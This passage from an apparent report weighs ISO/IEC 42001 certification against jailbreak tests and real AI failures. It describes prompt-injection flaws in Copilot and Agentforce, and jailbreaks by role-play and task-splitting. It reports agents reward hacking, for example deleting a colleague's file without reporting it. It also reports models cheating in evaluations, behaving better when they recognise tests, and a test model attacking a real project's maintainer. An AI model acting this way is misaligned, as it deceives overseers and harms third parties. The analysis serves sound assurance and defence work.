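The researchers calculated the costs for the weaker models by dividing what they spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, so they used the rule of three, by which up to about three in every 1,000 such attacks could still be universal. At that rate, an attacker who kept choosing attacks at random would spend more than $14,000 on average before finding a universal one, though a lucky attacker could spend much less.

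This resembles claim 4 because it describes an attacker, a method and a budget, but it lacks the design review and graded scale that Common Criteria evaluators use. It also does not cover someone who uses different attacks. The researchers deliberately excluded methods that adapt to a live target, which they consider more effective against the best-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, describes the result for the two stronger models as "not a certificate of safety".

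The dollar amounts also depend on how careful the attacker is assumed to be. The launch post puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. In the technical report, an attacker who screens attacks cheaply and then confirms that the promising ones work reliably would spend $206, and one who tests every candidate in full would spend $954. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than any single price because it did not change when the researchers varied these assumptions.

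Each model was also weaker in some domains than in others. In the biological domain, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four, including Grok 4.5. A company choosing a model for a biology laboratory could reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same test than one choosing a model for a software team.

### Cisco's test of 15 models

In a longer conversation, an attacker can react to a refusal and try again. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares attacks of this kind with single-message attacks. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products, including some for AI, and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

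Researchers sent 2,006 single messages to each of 15 models, then made 6,986 attacks across longer conversations. The success rate of these longer attacks ranged from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the rate against Grok fell to 43.47%. A customer of a product built on Grok might not know which setting the vendor had chosen.

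| Model | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

In single-message tests alone, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would have looked almost equal, and Nova 2 Lite would have ranked among the weaker models. Amazon's three models all did better in longer conversations than against single messages. Conley and Chang do not claim to know why the results of the two kinds of test differ, but they recommend that buyers ask vendors for both.

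Small differences between models are less reliable than the two decimal places suggest. Each model faced about 466 attacks, spread across only about 97 longer conversations. The margin of error for Nova 2 Lite would be about ±2.5 percentage points if the attacks were independent, and about ±5.4 points in the extreme case where all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is far too large for this uncertainty to matter, but the one-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini could easily be chance.

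Conley and Chang also chose their attacks partly because they tend to work, so a rate of 24.68% does not mean that a quarter of real attacks succeed. They tested the models without the instructions, filters and access controls that a finished product adds. The chatbot's buyer might face less risk than the figure suggests if the vendor has added good filters, or more if the vendor has connected the model to customer records.

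### The scores beside the certificates

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but comparing their certificates with these scores makes sense only if the certificates cover the tested services. Both teams reached the models through APIs. Anthropic's certificate appears to cover its API, and OpenAI's appears to cover its models, if the company does hold a certificate. Google's would cover a Gemini model tested through Google Cloud, but might not cover one tested another way.

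| Developer | Apparent scope of the certificate | Timm and colleagues: cost to break newest model | Conley and Chang: success in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products and API | Over $14,000 | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| OpenAI | Products and models, if certified | Over $14,000 | 12.18% to 24.68% |
| Google | Google Cloud, Workspace and Gemini app | $278 | 73.35% |

Subject to those doubts about scope, a buyer could not have used the certificate, which all three developers advertised, to tell their models apart or to predict that FAR.AI could break one of them for $278. Google's model did much worse than the other two developers' models in both tests, although the tests differ in their attacks, forbidden behaviours and scoring.

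Defenders of certification could argue that developers with a certificate should be compared with developers without one. A serious comparison would need the certificate scopes of many more developers, including Amazon, whose models had both the lowest rate in longer conversations and the highest against single messages. If Grok's developer, which FAR.AI lists as SpaceXAI, had no certificate, its poor results would fit the idea that certification screens out weak vendors. But that would be only one company, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse in Cisco's longer conversations than Grok 4.1 Fast did with reasoning on.

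Differences between models are easier to interpret when the same company made them. Attacks in longer conversations succeeded about twice as often against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as against GPT-5.4 Mini. Both models appear to be covered by the same management system, which lets OpenAI accept a different level of remaining risk for each.

### Cheating without an attacker

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. One form is what Gray Swan calls reward hacking, where the agent appears to complete an ordinary task but takes a forbidden or dishonest shortcut. Gray Swan's test for this has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using,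 then finished without reporting the deletion.

In Gray Swan's December 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold.

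None of these figures measures resistance to attackers, so an agent that never cheated could still hand a customer's record to anyone who used the right wording. Gray Swan tests this resistance separately. In its tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a model that resisted every attack could delete a colleague's files to finish its task.

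The two properties may be related. InternetUA mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to look more closely at how an agent behaves elsewhere, but it does not measure how often attacks on the agent succeed.

Cheating can also spoil the tests themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must break into a simulated system to find a hidden code. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system outside the task. When AISI later asked the models about the cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning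 often did not mention it.

AISI reads the records of its published tests to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. It reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another group that tests AI models. Cheating could also affect the chatbot vendor's attack tests if the vendor had an AI agent run them. An auditor who read "2,000 attempts, no successes" would need some evidence that the agent had made the attempts.

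### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" in AISI's tests.

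AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. Testers have good reason to do this when measuring what a model can do, since a refusal would hide its abilities. But the result is weak evidence of how often the version on sale would do the same with its safeguards on. The test also involved no adversarial input, because nobody outside the test had tried to turn the model against the project.

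In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to press accounts of agents "going rogue" because the phrase treats software as a person and obscures other problems. In this case, those include how AISI isolated its test from the internet and why the model treated an outsider's project as a legitimate target.

In its October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario to test the innocent explanation that the model had taken the project for part of the simulation. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results make that explanation hard to defend. They also suggest that a buyer cannot find out how an agent will act by asking it.

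Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The incident does not show that Anthropic's management system failed to meet ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can have a sound procedure for investigating incidents and still have a model that causes one. The published assessment is roughly what such a procedure should produce.

### What a test result leaves open

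AISI's follow-up also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but more often said they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the models may behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. Testers would measure an attack rate of 2%, but the rate could be 10% in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

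A model's recognition that it is being tested probably distorts tests of its own conduct as an agent more than tests of jailbreaks. A real attacker's message may look just like a tester's, so a model that refuses the tester's message because it looks like a test will often refuse the attacker's too. That protection would disappear if an attacker found wording that looked like ordinary work. Testers can reduce the problem by making their scenarios more realistic, but AISI's incident shows that realism is dangerous when it extends to other people's systems.

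Buyers also rarely use the configuration that researchers tested. Neither FAR.AI nor Cisco examined the failures that a vendor's own prompt, records and tools can cause. Gray Swan's separate benchmark for prompt injection would be more relevant to the chatbot's buyer, but only a test of the vendor's own product would cover its records and tools.

New attacks can make a test result out of date, as they can for a certified firewall. FAR.AI promises to revise its set of attacks, so a vendor quoting a leaderboard position would have to give the date and the version of the standard.

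A model update can improve security in one domain without improving it overall. FAR.AI's expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many as Grok 4.3, and the total from the random search rose.

FAR.AI finished its tests in the week of 13 July 2026. By early December, Gray Swan was publishing results for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, the successors to the two models that FAR.AI had been unable to break.

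## Certified organisations whose AI failed in deployment

Some AI products have failed while customers were using them, and several of those products came from companies that advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. To count as the failure of a certified organisation's AI, an incident has to meet three conditions:

- The company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time.
- The scope of the certificate included the product that failed.
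- The company, a regulator or outside researchers documented the failure.

Some deployment failures cause harm, such as data theft. Others are exposures, in which a product on sale has a flaw that someone could exploit, but no victim has been confirmed. The July 2026 incident at AISI does not count as a deployment failure because it happened in a test with the model's safeguards switched off.

| Incident | Became public | Certificate in force? | Product in scope? | Counts? |
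|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak flaw, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SearchLeak flaw, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential emails, Copilot Chat | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intrusions with Anthropic's Claude Code | November 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Yes, with that doubt |
| Web-form flaw, Salesforce Agentforce | April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
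| ForcedLeak flaw, Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Not for another five days | Yes, from then on | No |
| Web-form flaw, Microsoft Copilot Studio | April 2026 | Yes, for other products | Not listed | No |
| Malicious code, Amazon Q Developer | July 2025 | Yes, for other products | Not listed | No |
| Command flaw, Snowflake Cortex Code | April 2026 | Announcement undated | Unknown | Undecided |

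Google's Gemini app is not in the table, although it has one of the older certificates. Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024) claimed that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". The poor results for Gemini models in the previous section came from attack tests, so they do not meet the table's conditions, and the app's absence is not evidence of a better record.

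### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs, leak a user's data. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the attacker sent the victim an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. Without the victim clicking anything, Copilot read the email while scanning their messages, followed the instructions, collected sensitive material and hid where the instructions had come from.

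This was a prompt injection, and it is close to what the chatbot's buyer fears. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, the text available to the model when it answers, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Aim thought it very likely that Copilot's default settings had left a typical customer at risk. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the scale security teams use to rank vulnerabilities by severity, and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

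Aim told Microsoft about the problem in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had announced Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 25 March, so for at least five weeks the certificate covered a product with a critical flaw that Microsoft knew about.

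The time Microsoft took to repair the flaw Aim reported did not necessarily breach the standard, which does not require products to be free of flaws and sets no deadline for repairs. An auditor who saw Aim's report while it was still open could have found that Microsoft had recorded it, assigned it to a team and started work. If Microsoft's own procedure had required a faster repair, the delay would have been a nonconformity, but Microsoft has not published such a deadline.

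The slow repair does raise a question about the management system. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side", partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about the vulnerability. Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities, and clause 7 requires competent staff. An auditor could therefore reasonably have asked who was responsible for prompt injection in Copilot and what training they had. But EchoLeak was a new kind of flaw, and even a well-run company might have taken a while to find the right people.

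A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another critical flaw in Copilot, called SearchLeak. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an attack that combined prompt injection with conventional web flaws. An attacker could use a specially made link to steal emails and authentication codes. Microsoft patched this flaw too. The entry describes the theft as having happened, but an AI system wrote that assessment and it identifies no victim, so it is safer to count SearchLeak as an exposure than as a confirmed theft.

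Clause 10 requires an organisation to correct its failures and look for their causes. Microsoft may have done this after the first flaw and still had a second of the same general kind. Gruss traced EchoLeak to the basic design of AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted data together. If that is right, Microsoft could have closed every route it knew about and left others open. The standard allows this if the company has assessed the remaining risk and a designated manager has accepted it.

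Neither flaw has visibly affected the certificate, and Microsoft still lists Copilot and Copilot Chat as in scope. Bell names Mastermind as the certification body, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service.

### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Copilot has also failed without an attacker. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some of those emails anyway.

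According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and it was rolling out a fix by 10 February. In the advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most of the affected environments by 20 February.

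Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The emails belonged to the user asking the questions, so the exposure was much smaller than with EchoLeak. But an employee might still paste a Copilot summary into a report without noticing that part of it came from a confidential message. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) goes further and describes privacy breaches, again in AI-generated text.

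Microsoft also said, in a statement that GMX reproduces, that its data protection policies had "remained intact" but that Copilot's behaviour fell short of what the company intended. The customers' policies did remain in place, but Copilot did not apply them to two folders.

This case comes closer to a nonconformity than EchoLeak does, because ordinary testing could have caught the fault. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder looks like an easy test of the policy. If Microsoft's documented test plan included Sent Items and the team skipped that step, an auditor could raise a nonconformity. This would be harder if the plan never mentioned the folder, because the standard lets each company choose its own tests.

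The answer may also depend on when the fault appeared. If it had existed since Microsoft introduced the policy, the original tests missed it. If a later update caused it, the team should have checked the policy again afterwards. TechInformed notes that Microsoft's incident record does not give the date, the number of customers affected or the number of emails processed.

Copilot's first surveillance audit was due by March 2026, so the auditors may have finished before customers reported the fault. If they came afterwards, they could still have concluded that Microsoft had received the complaints, identified the cause and released a fix, as its management system required.

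### Intrusions with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

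Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The hackers jailbroke it by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The Copilot flaws, by contrast, exposed users to attacks by outsiders. The Claude case is the only one of the five with confirmed victims of an attack.

Anthropic had held its certificate since January, but it is unclear whether the certificate covered the hackers' accounts. The help page where Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover consumer plans, even when people on those plans use Claude Code. Anthropic did not say which kind of account the hackers had. If they used consumer accounts, the incident may fail the second condition.

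Anthropic's response matches what a management system is supposed to produce. The company banned accounts as it identified them, spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and notified authorities and affected organisations. It then improved the classifiers that flag suspicious use and began developing ways to detect attacks earlier. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data during the attacks, which a company advertising its product might have left out.

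It is harder to judge whether the management system worked well before September. The impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 has to consider foreseeable misuse, and this kind was foreseeable. Anthropic had published a threat report in August 2025, and in June it had identified a campaign in which people directed Claude more closely during intrusions than in September. An auditor could check whether Anthropic revised its risk assessment after that discovery. If it did, and judged the existing safeguards adequate for the time being, the September attacks would show that this judgement was wrong, but the standard does not require every such judgement to be right.

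The speed of detection would matter too. Anthropic writes that the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that the system made several requests a second at the attack's peak. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

The attacks do not appear to have affected Anthropic's certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance created or renewed its register entry for the certificate on 21 October, about a month after Anthropic detected the attacks and a few weeks before they became public. It is not clear from the entry whether the certification body, Schellman, knew about them.

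The organisations these hackers attacked may never have bought anything from Anthropic, and they could not have protected themselves by asking for its Statement of Applicability or choosing another vendor. Most discussions of certificates assume instead that the person at risk is a customer who can ask the vendor questions.

### Web forms and Salesforce Agentforce

Companies use Agentforce, from the business software maker Salesforce, to build AI agents that deal with customers and their records, so it is the closest of these products to the chatbot in our example. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* (2025) lists a certificate for Agentforce, Slack AI and the company's AI platform, valid from 30 September 2025 to 29 September 2028.

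Five days before the certificate began, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) gives its severity as 9.4. An attacker could hide instructions in the form that potential customers use to request information on a company's website. When Agentforce later processed the form, it could follow the instructions and reveal customer records. According to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (ThaiCERT, 2025), the flaw affected organisations that had switched on the feature for turning such forms into sales leads.

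ForcedLeak does not meet the first condition, but a similar flaw came to light less than seven months later, while the certificate was in force. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that researchers at Capsule Security found a way to extract company data from Agentforce through public forms. Salesforce patched the flaw. The OECD entry also says that attackers exploited it in practice, but identifies no one who did so other than the researchers who found it.

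After ForcedLeak, Salesforce had good reason to treat web forms as a route for attackers, and an auditor might expect its risk assessment to cover them by April 2026. However, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new assessment at planned intervals and when the organisation proposes significant changes. A company that reviewed its risks every July could have repaired ForcedLeak in September and not formally reconsidered web forms by April without breaking that rule. A company that had reconsidered them could also conform even if the safeguards it added proved inadequate.

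Salesforce had told customers that the certificate "isn't just a badge" and called it proof that the company combines rapid innovation with governance. That claim is about governance, so the second flaw does not disprove it. But a customer who took it to mean that Agentforce would keep hidden instructions from reaching customer records would have been wrong within seven months.

Capsule found the same kind of flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, but that part of the finding does not count as a failure of a certified product. Microsoft's certificates cover Copilot and Copilot Chat and, according to Microsoft, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Neither list includes Copilot Studio, though a buyer could easily assume from its name that it is covered.

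### Two products with uncertain or missing cover

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate that covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Patil lists these four services in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. The incident in July 2025 involved Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that is not one of the four.

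AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an intruder used a credential with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the assistant's public source code, and that AWS then released it. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the code contained a "wiper" prompt, which aims to destroy data. Developers had installed the assistant more than 964,000 times since its launch, though not all of them would have received the bad release. A mistake in the intruder's code stopped it from running. AWS revoked the credential, removed the code and issued a new version.

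Four months later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. The auditors did not have to examine Amazon Q Developer if it was outside the scope. A customer who read only the audit result might assume that no AWS AI product had a security failure that year.

The scope of the certificate held by Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, is unknown. Snowflake's undated announcement does not list the products covered, though it tells customers where to get the certificate. In April 2026, a flaw in the company's coding agent, Cortex Code, became public. NIST's *CVE-2026-6442 Detail* explains that an attacker could plant commands in material the agent would read, such as someone else's code, and make the agent run them on the user's computer without permission. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity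 at 8.3. Snowflake's fix installs automatically when the user restarts the program.

NIST describes exploitation as "non-deterministic and model-dependent", so a vendor that tried the attack once and saw it fail could wrongly conclude that its product was safe.

### When the certified organisation only uses AI

A company that uses AI made by others can also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft tells customers that they may cite Copilot's certificate in their own compliance assessments but must hire an assessor to evaluate their own controls and processes. None of the public accounts of these failures names a certified customer, but the email failure shows how a certified customer's AI could fail.

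Suppose a certified law firm was using Copilot Chat in January 2026. The firm had recognised that Copilot might reveal confidential emails and had correctly set up a data loss prevention (DLP) policy as its control. Its auditors had seen the policy and the record of its approval. Copilot then summarised a confidential email from the Sent Items folder because of an error in Microsoft's code. The firm and Microsoft could both have conformed to ISO/IEC 42001 even though the control was not working.

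The firm could have protected itself with a simple behavioural test. After Microsoft's fix had arrived, a writer at Office365ITPros sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot found the email but did not disclose its contents. The same test in January would probably have revealed the fault, because the test email would have been in Sent Items. A firm that ran the test every week could have switched Copilot Chat off before Microsoft issued its advisory.

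### Who found the faults

The companies in the five cases responded to the failures, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Microsoft and Salesforce repaired faults others had reported to them, and Anthropic investigated an attack it had detected itself. A vendor without a working process might have ignored or lost Aim's report, and the certificate gives a buyer some reason to expect that a vendor will act on such reports.

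Outsiders found the fault in four of the five cases. Aim, Varonis and Capsule each found one, and customers noticed the email failure. In those four cases, the vendor's own tests had either missed the fault or not led to a repair before customers were exposed. These cases can't be used to estimate what share of faults vendors' tests catch, because the public usually doesn't hear about faults that vendors find and repair before release.

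The companies disclosed very different amounts of detail. Anthropic gave the approximate number of targets, described how the hackers had used Claude and admitted that some intrusions had succeeded. Microsoft confirmed the email failure but did not say how many customers it affected. ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves it to the company to decide how much detail to give.

No certification body has publicly suspended or withdrawn a certificate over any of the five failures. This is expected under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which reserves suspension for cases such as a persistent or serious failure to meet the certification requirements, not a product flaw alone. The certification bodies may also have asked for corrections privately. For example, if Mastermind had recorded a minor nonconformity over the slow EchoLeak repair, Microsoft could have submitted a correction plan and kept its certificate, and customers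 might have learned of the nonconformity only from the audit report.

### The comparison with Grok

A product from a company without a certificate would make a useful comparison. xAI's Grok is the obvious candidate because it did poorly in the tests described earlier, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that xAI has no certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) contain only a questionnaire that the company filled in about its own security. Listing is voluntary, so the lack of an ISO/IEC 42001 entry is weak evidence that xAI has no certificate. xAI (2025) writes in its safety framework that it "references" ISO/IEC 42001 and considers it during annual reviews. It does not claim to hold a certificate, although the framework would have been a natural place to mention one.

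If xAI is indeed uncertified, the comparison is awkward for defenders of certification in one respect, because xAI publishes two numerical limits for releasing a model, and ISO/IEC 42001 would have allowed it to keep both limits private. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest in less than half of the cases in MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

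Because the limits are public, anyone can criticise them. The MASK limit is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The limit for restricted questions does not specify whether the test includes jailbreaks. The document also gives the limits without the results, so a reader learns what xAI would accept but not how Grok performed. Even so, a buyer can learn more about release criteria from this document than from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate of a company that keeps its criteria secret.

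### Why the cases give no failure rate

The five cases show that an AI product covered by a certificate can still leak data or help attackers. One well-documented case would have been enough to show this. The cases don't show whether certified companies fail more or less often than others. That comparison would require counts of failures and deployments for both groups, and neither count exists.

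Whether a certified product appears to have a worse record than an uncertified one can depend on whether failures are counted per product or per seat. Copilot had three documented failures in the 15 months after Microsoft announced its certificate, and 15 million paid seats by early 2026, according to Office365ITPros. If an uncertified vendor's assistant had 1,000 seats and one failure over the same period, Copilot would have three times as many failures, but the other assistant would have 5,000 times as many per seat. Neither comparison is quite right, because a single flaw may expose every customer or only those with a particular setting.

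Researchers also choose which products to study. Aim's team spent about three months analysing Copilot, and picked it partly because it is widely used. A team that can manage four such projects a year will probably study four popular products. If certified companies make all four, every flaw the team publishes will be in a certified company's product, even if the products nobody studied are much weaker.

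Incident databases do not remove these problems. The OECD entry on Agentforce classifies a finding by researchers as harm that had already occurred, and the SearchLeak entry is similar. Counting such entries would mix demonstrations with real thefts. Companies that invite outside researchers to examine their products would also appear to have more incidents than companies that discourage them.

Comparing one company before and after certification would avoid some of the differences between companies, but there are far too few published cases to do this. Agentforce had one published web-form flaw just before its certificate began and another within seven months. Those two flaws are consistent with the certificate having helped, made no difference or led Salesforce to relax.

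A useful study would need each certificate's start date and scope by product, and reports of all confirmed failures under a common definition. Certification bodies already have the certificate records, and vendors have much of the failure data. If they published both, researchers could follow certified and uncertified products over time, as they did with workplace injuries.

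## Schemes that join process audits to behavioural tests

Outsiders found the fault in four of the five failures of certified products. One remedy is to have someone other than the vendor attack the product before it is certified. Several certification schemes now do this or propose it, and authorities in Europe and Illinois have placed related duties on the largest developers. Whether this helps the chatbot's buyer depends on who runs the attacks, which version they attack and what happens after a bad result.

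### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard with more than 50 controls on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Each certificate covers a particular agent, not a management system. In August, for example, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, a platform it had developed.

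Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, was the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. In Schellman's description of the process, which the Cloud Security Alliance also publishes, AIUC's staff first help the vendor fill gaps in its policies and safeguards. AIUC then tests the agent in production with attacks that include prompt injections and attempts to extract data. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether it meets the standard.

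Accounts differ on who is responsible for the tests. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells attack-testing software, assigns them to the auditor. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says that AIUC runs the tests, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing operational controls. Schellman and BSI carry out the audits themselves, and their accounts fit Zeltser's.

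Tests in production are more useful to the chatbot's buyer than the tests by FAR.AI and Cisco, because they include the vendor's own prompt, tools and filters. AIUC-1 requires frequent tests in production. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for third parties to test an agent's resistance to harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. The certificate lasts 12 months, and according to Mindgard the vendor must pass the quarterly tests to keep it.

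Three months between tests is still a long time for an AI product. Suppose an agent had moved to Anthropic's newest model on every release day in 2025, and AIUC had tested it on the 13th of January, April, July and October. After switching to Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October, the agent would have run for 90 days before its next test, and switched again to Claude Opus 4.5 during that time.

None of these descriptions gives a maximum attack success rate. Mindgard writes that the vendor has to show that its controls withstood the attacks, or that it fixed the weaknesses and tested again. KPMG reports more than 900 technical tests of aIQ Capture, including prompt injections and checks for invented answers, but not how many the platform failed at first. Even if 200 of the tests were independent prompt injections and the platform resisted them all, the true attack success rate could still be as high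 as 1.5%.

The vendor also has some control over what AIUC tests. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. If the chatbot's vendor certified a version that answers questions about opening hours, the certificate would be of little use to a buyer of the version that reads customer records. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly test.

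Mindgard also found no published rule on how long a vendor has to fix the problem after failing a test, or on whether the certificate remains valid in the meantime. A buyer could set its own terms in the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to report a failed quarterly test within five days.

The scheme's first customer was ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the others. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, a financial software company, joined them in November. Fin is the closest to the chatbot in our example because it sells a customer service agent, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists data leakage among the risks for such agents. KPMG also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. So does Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and also has a SOC 2 type 2 report.

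Other assurance organisations have begun to build on AIUC-1. Since July 2026, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October AICPA, which defines SOC 2 examinations, joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes this as a combination of the two schemes. If the combined report lists the attacks and their results, as a SOC 2 type 2 report does for the accountant's tests, it will give readers a proper version of claim 3, with numbers, which the certificate alone does not provide.

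### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It sends a chatbot about 12,000 secret prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. Automated evaluators judge the answers, and MLCommons grades the system from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons has since been building an assurance scheme on the benchmark.

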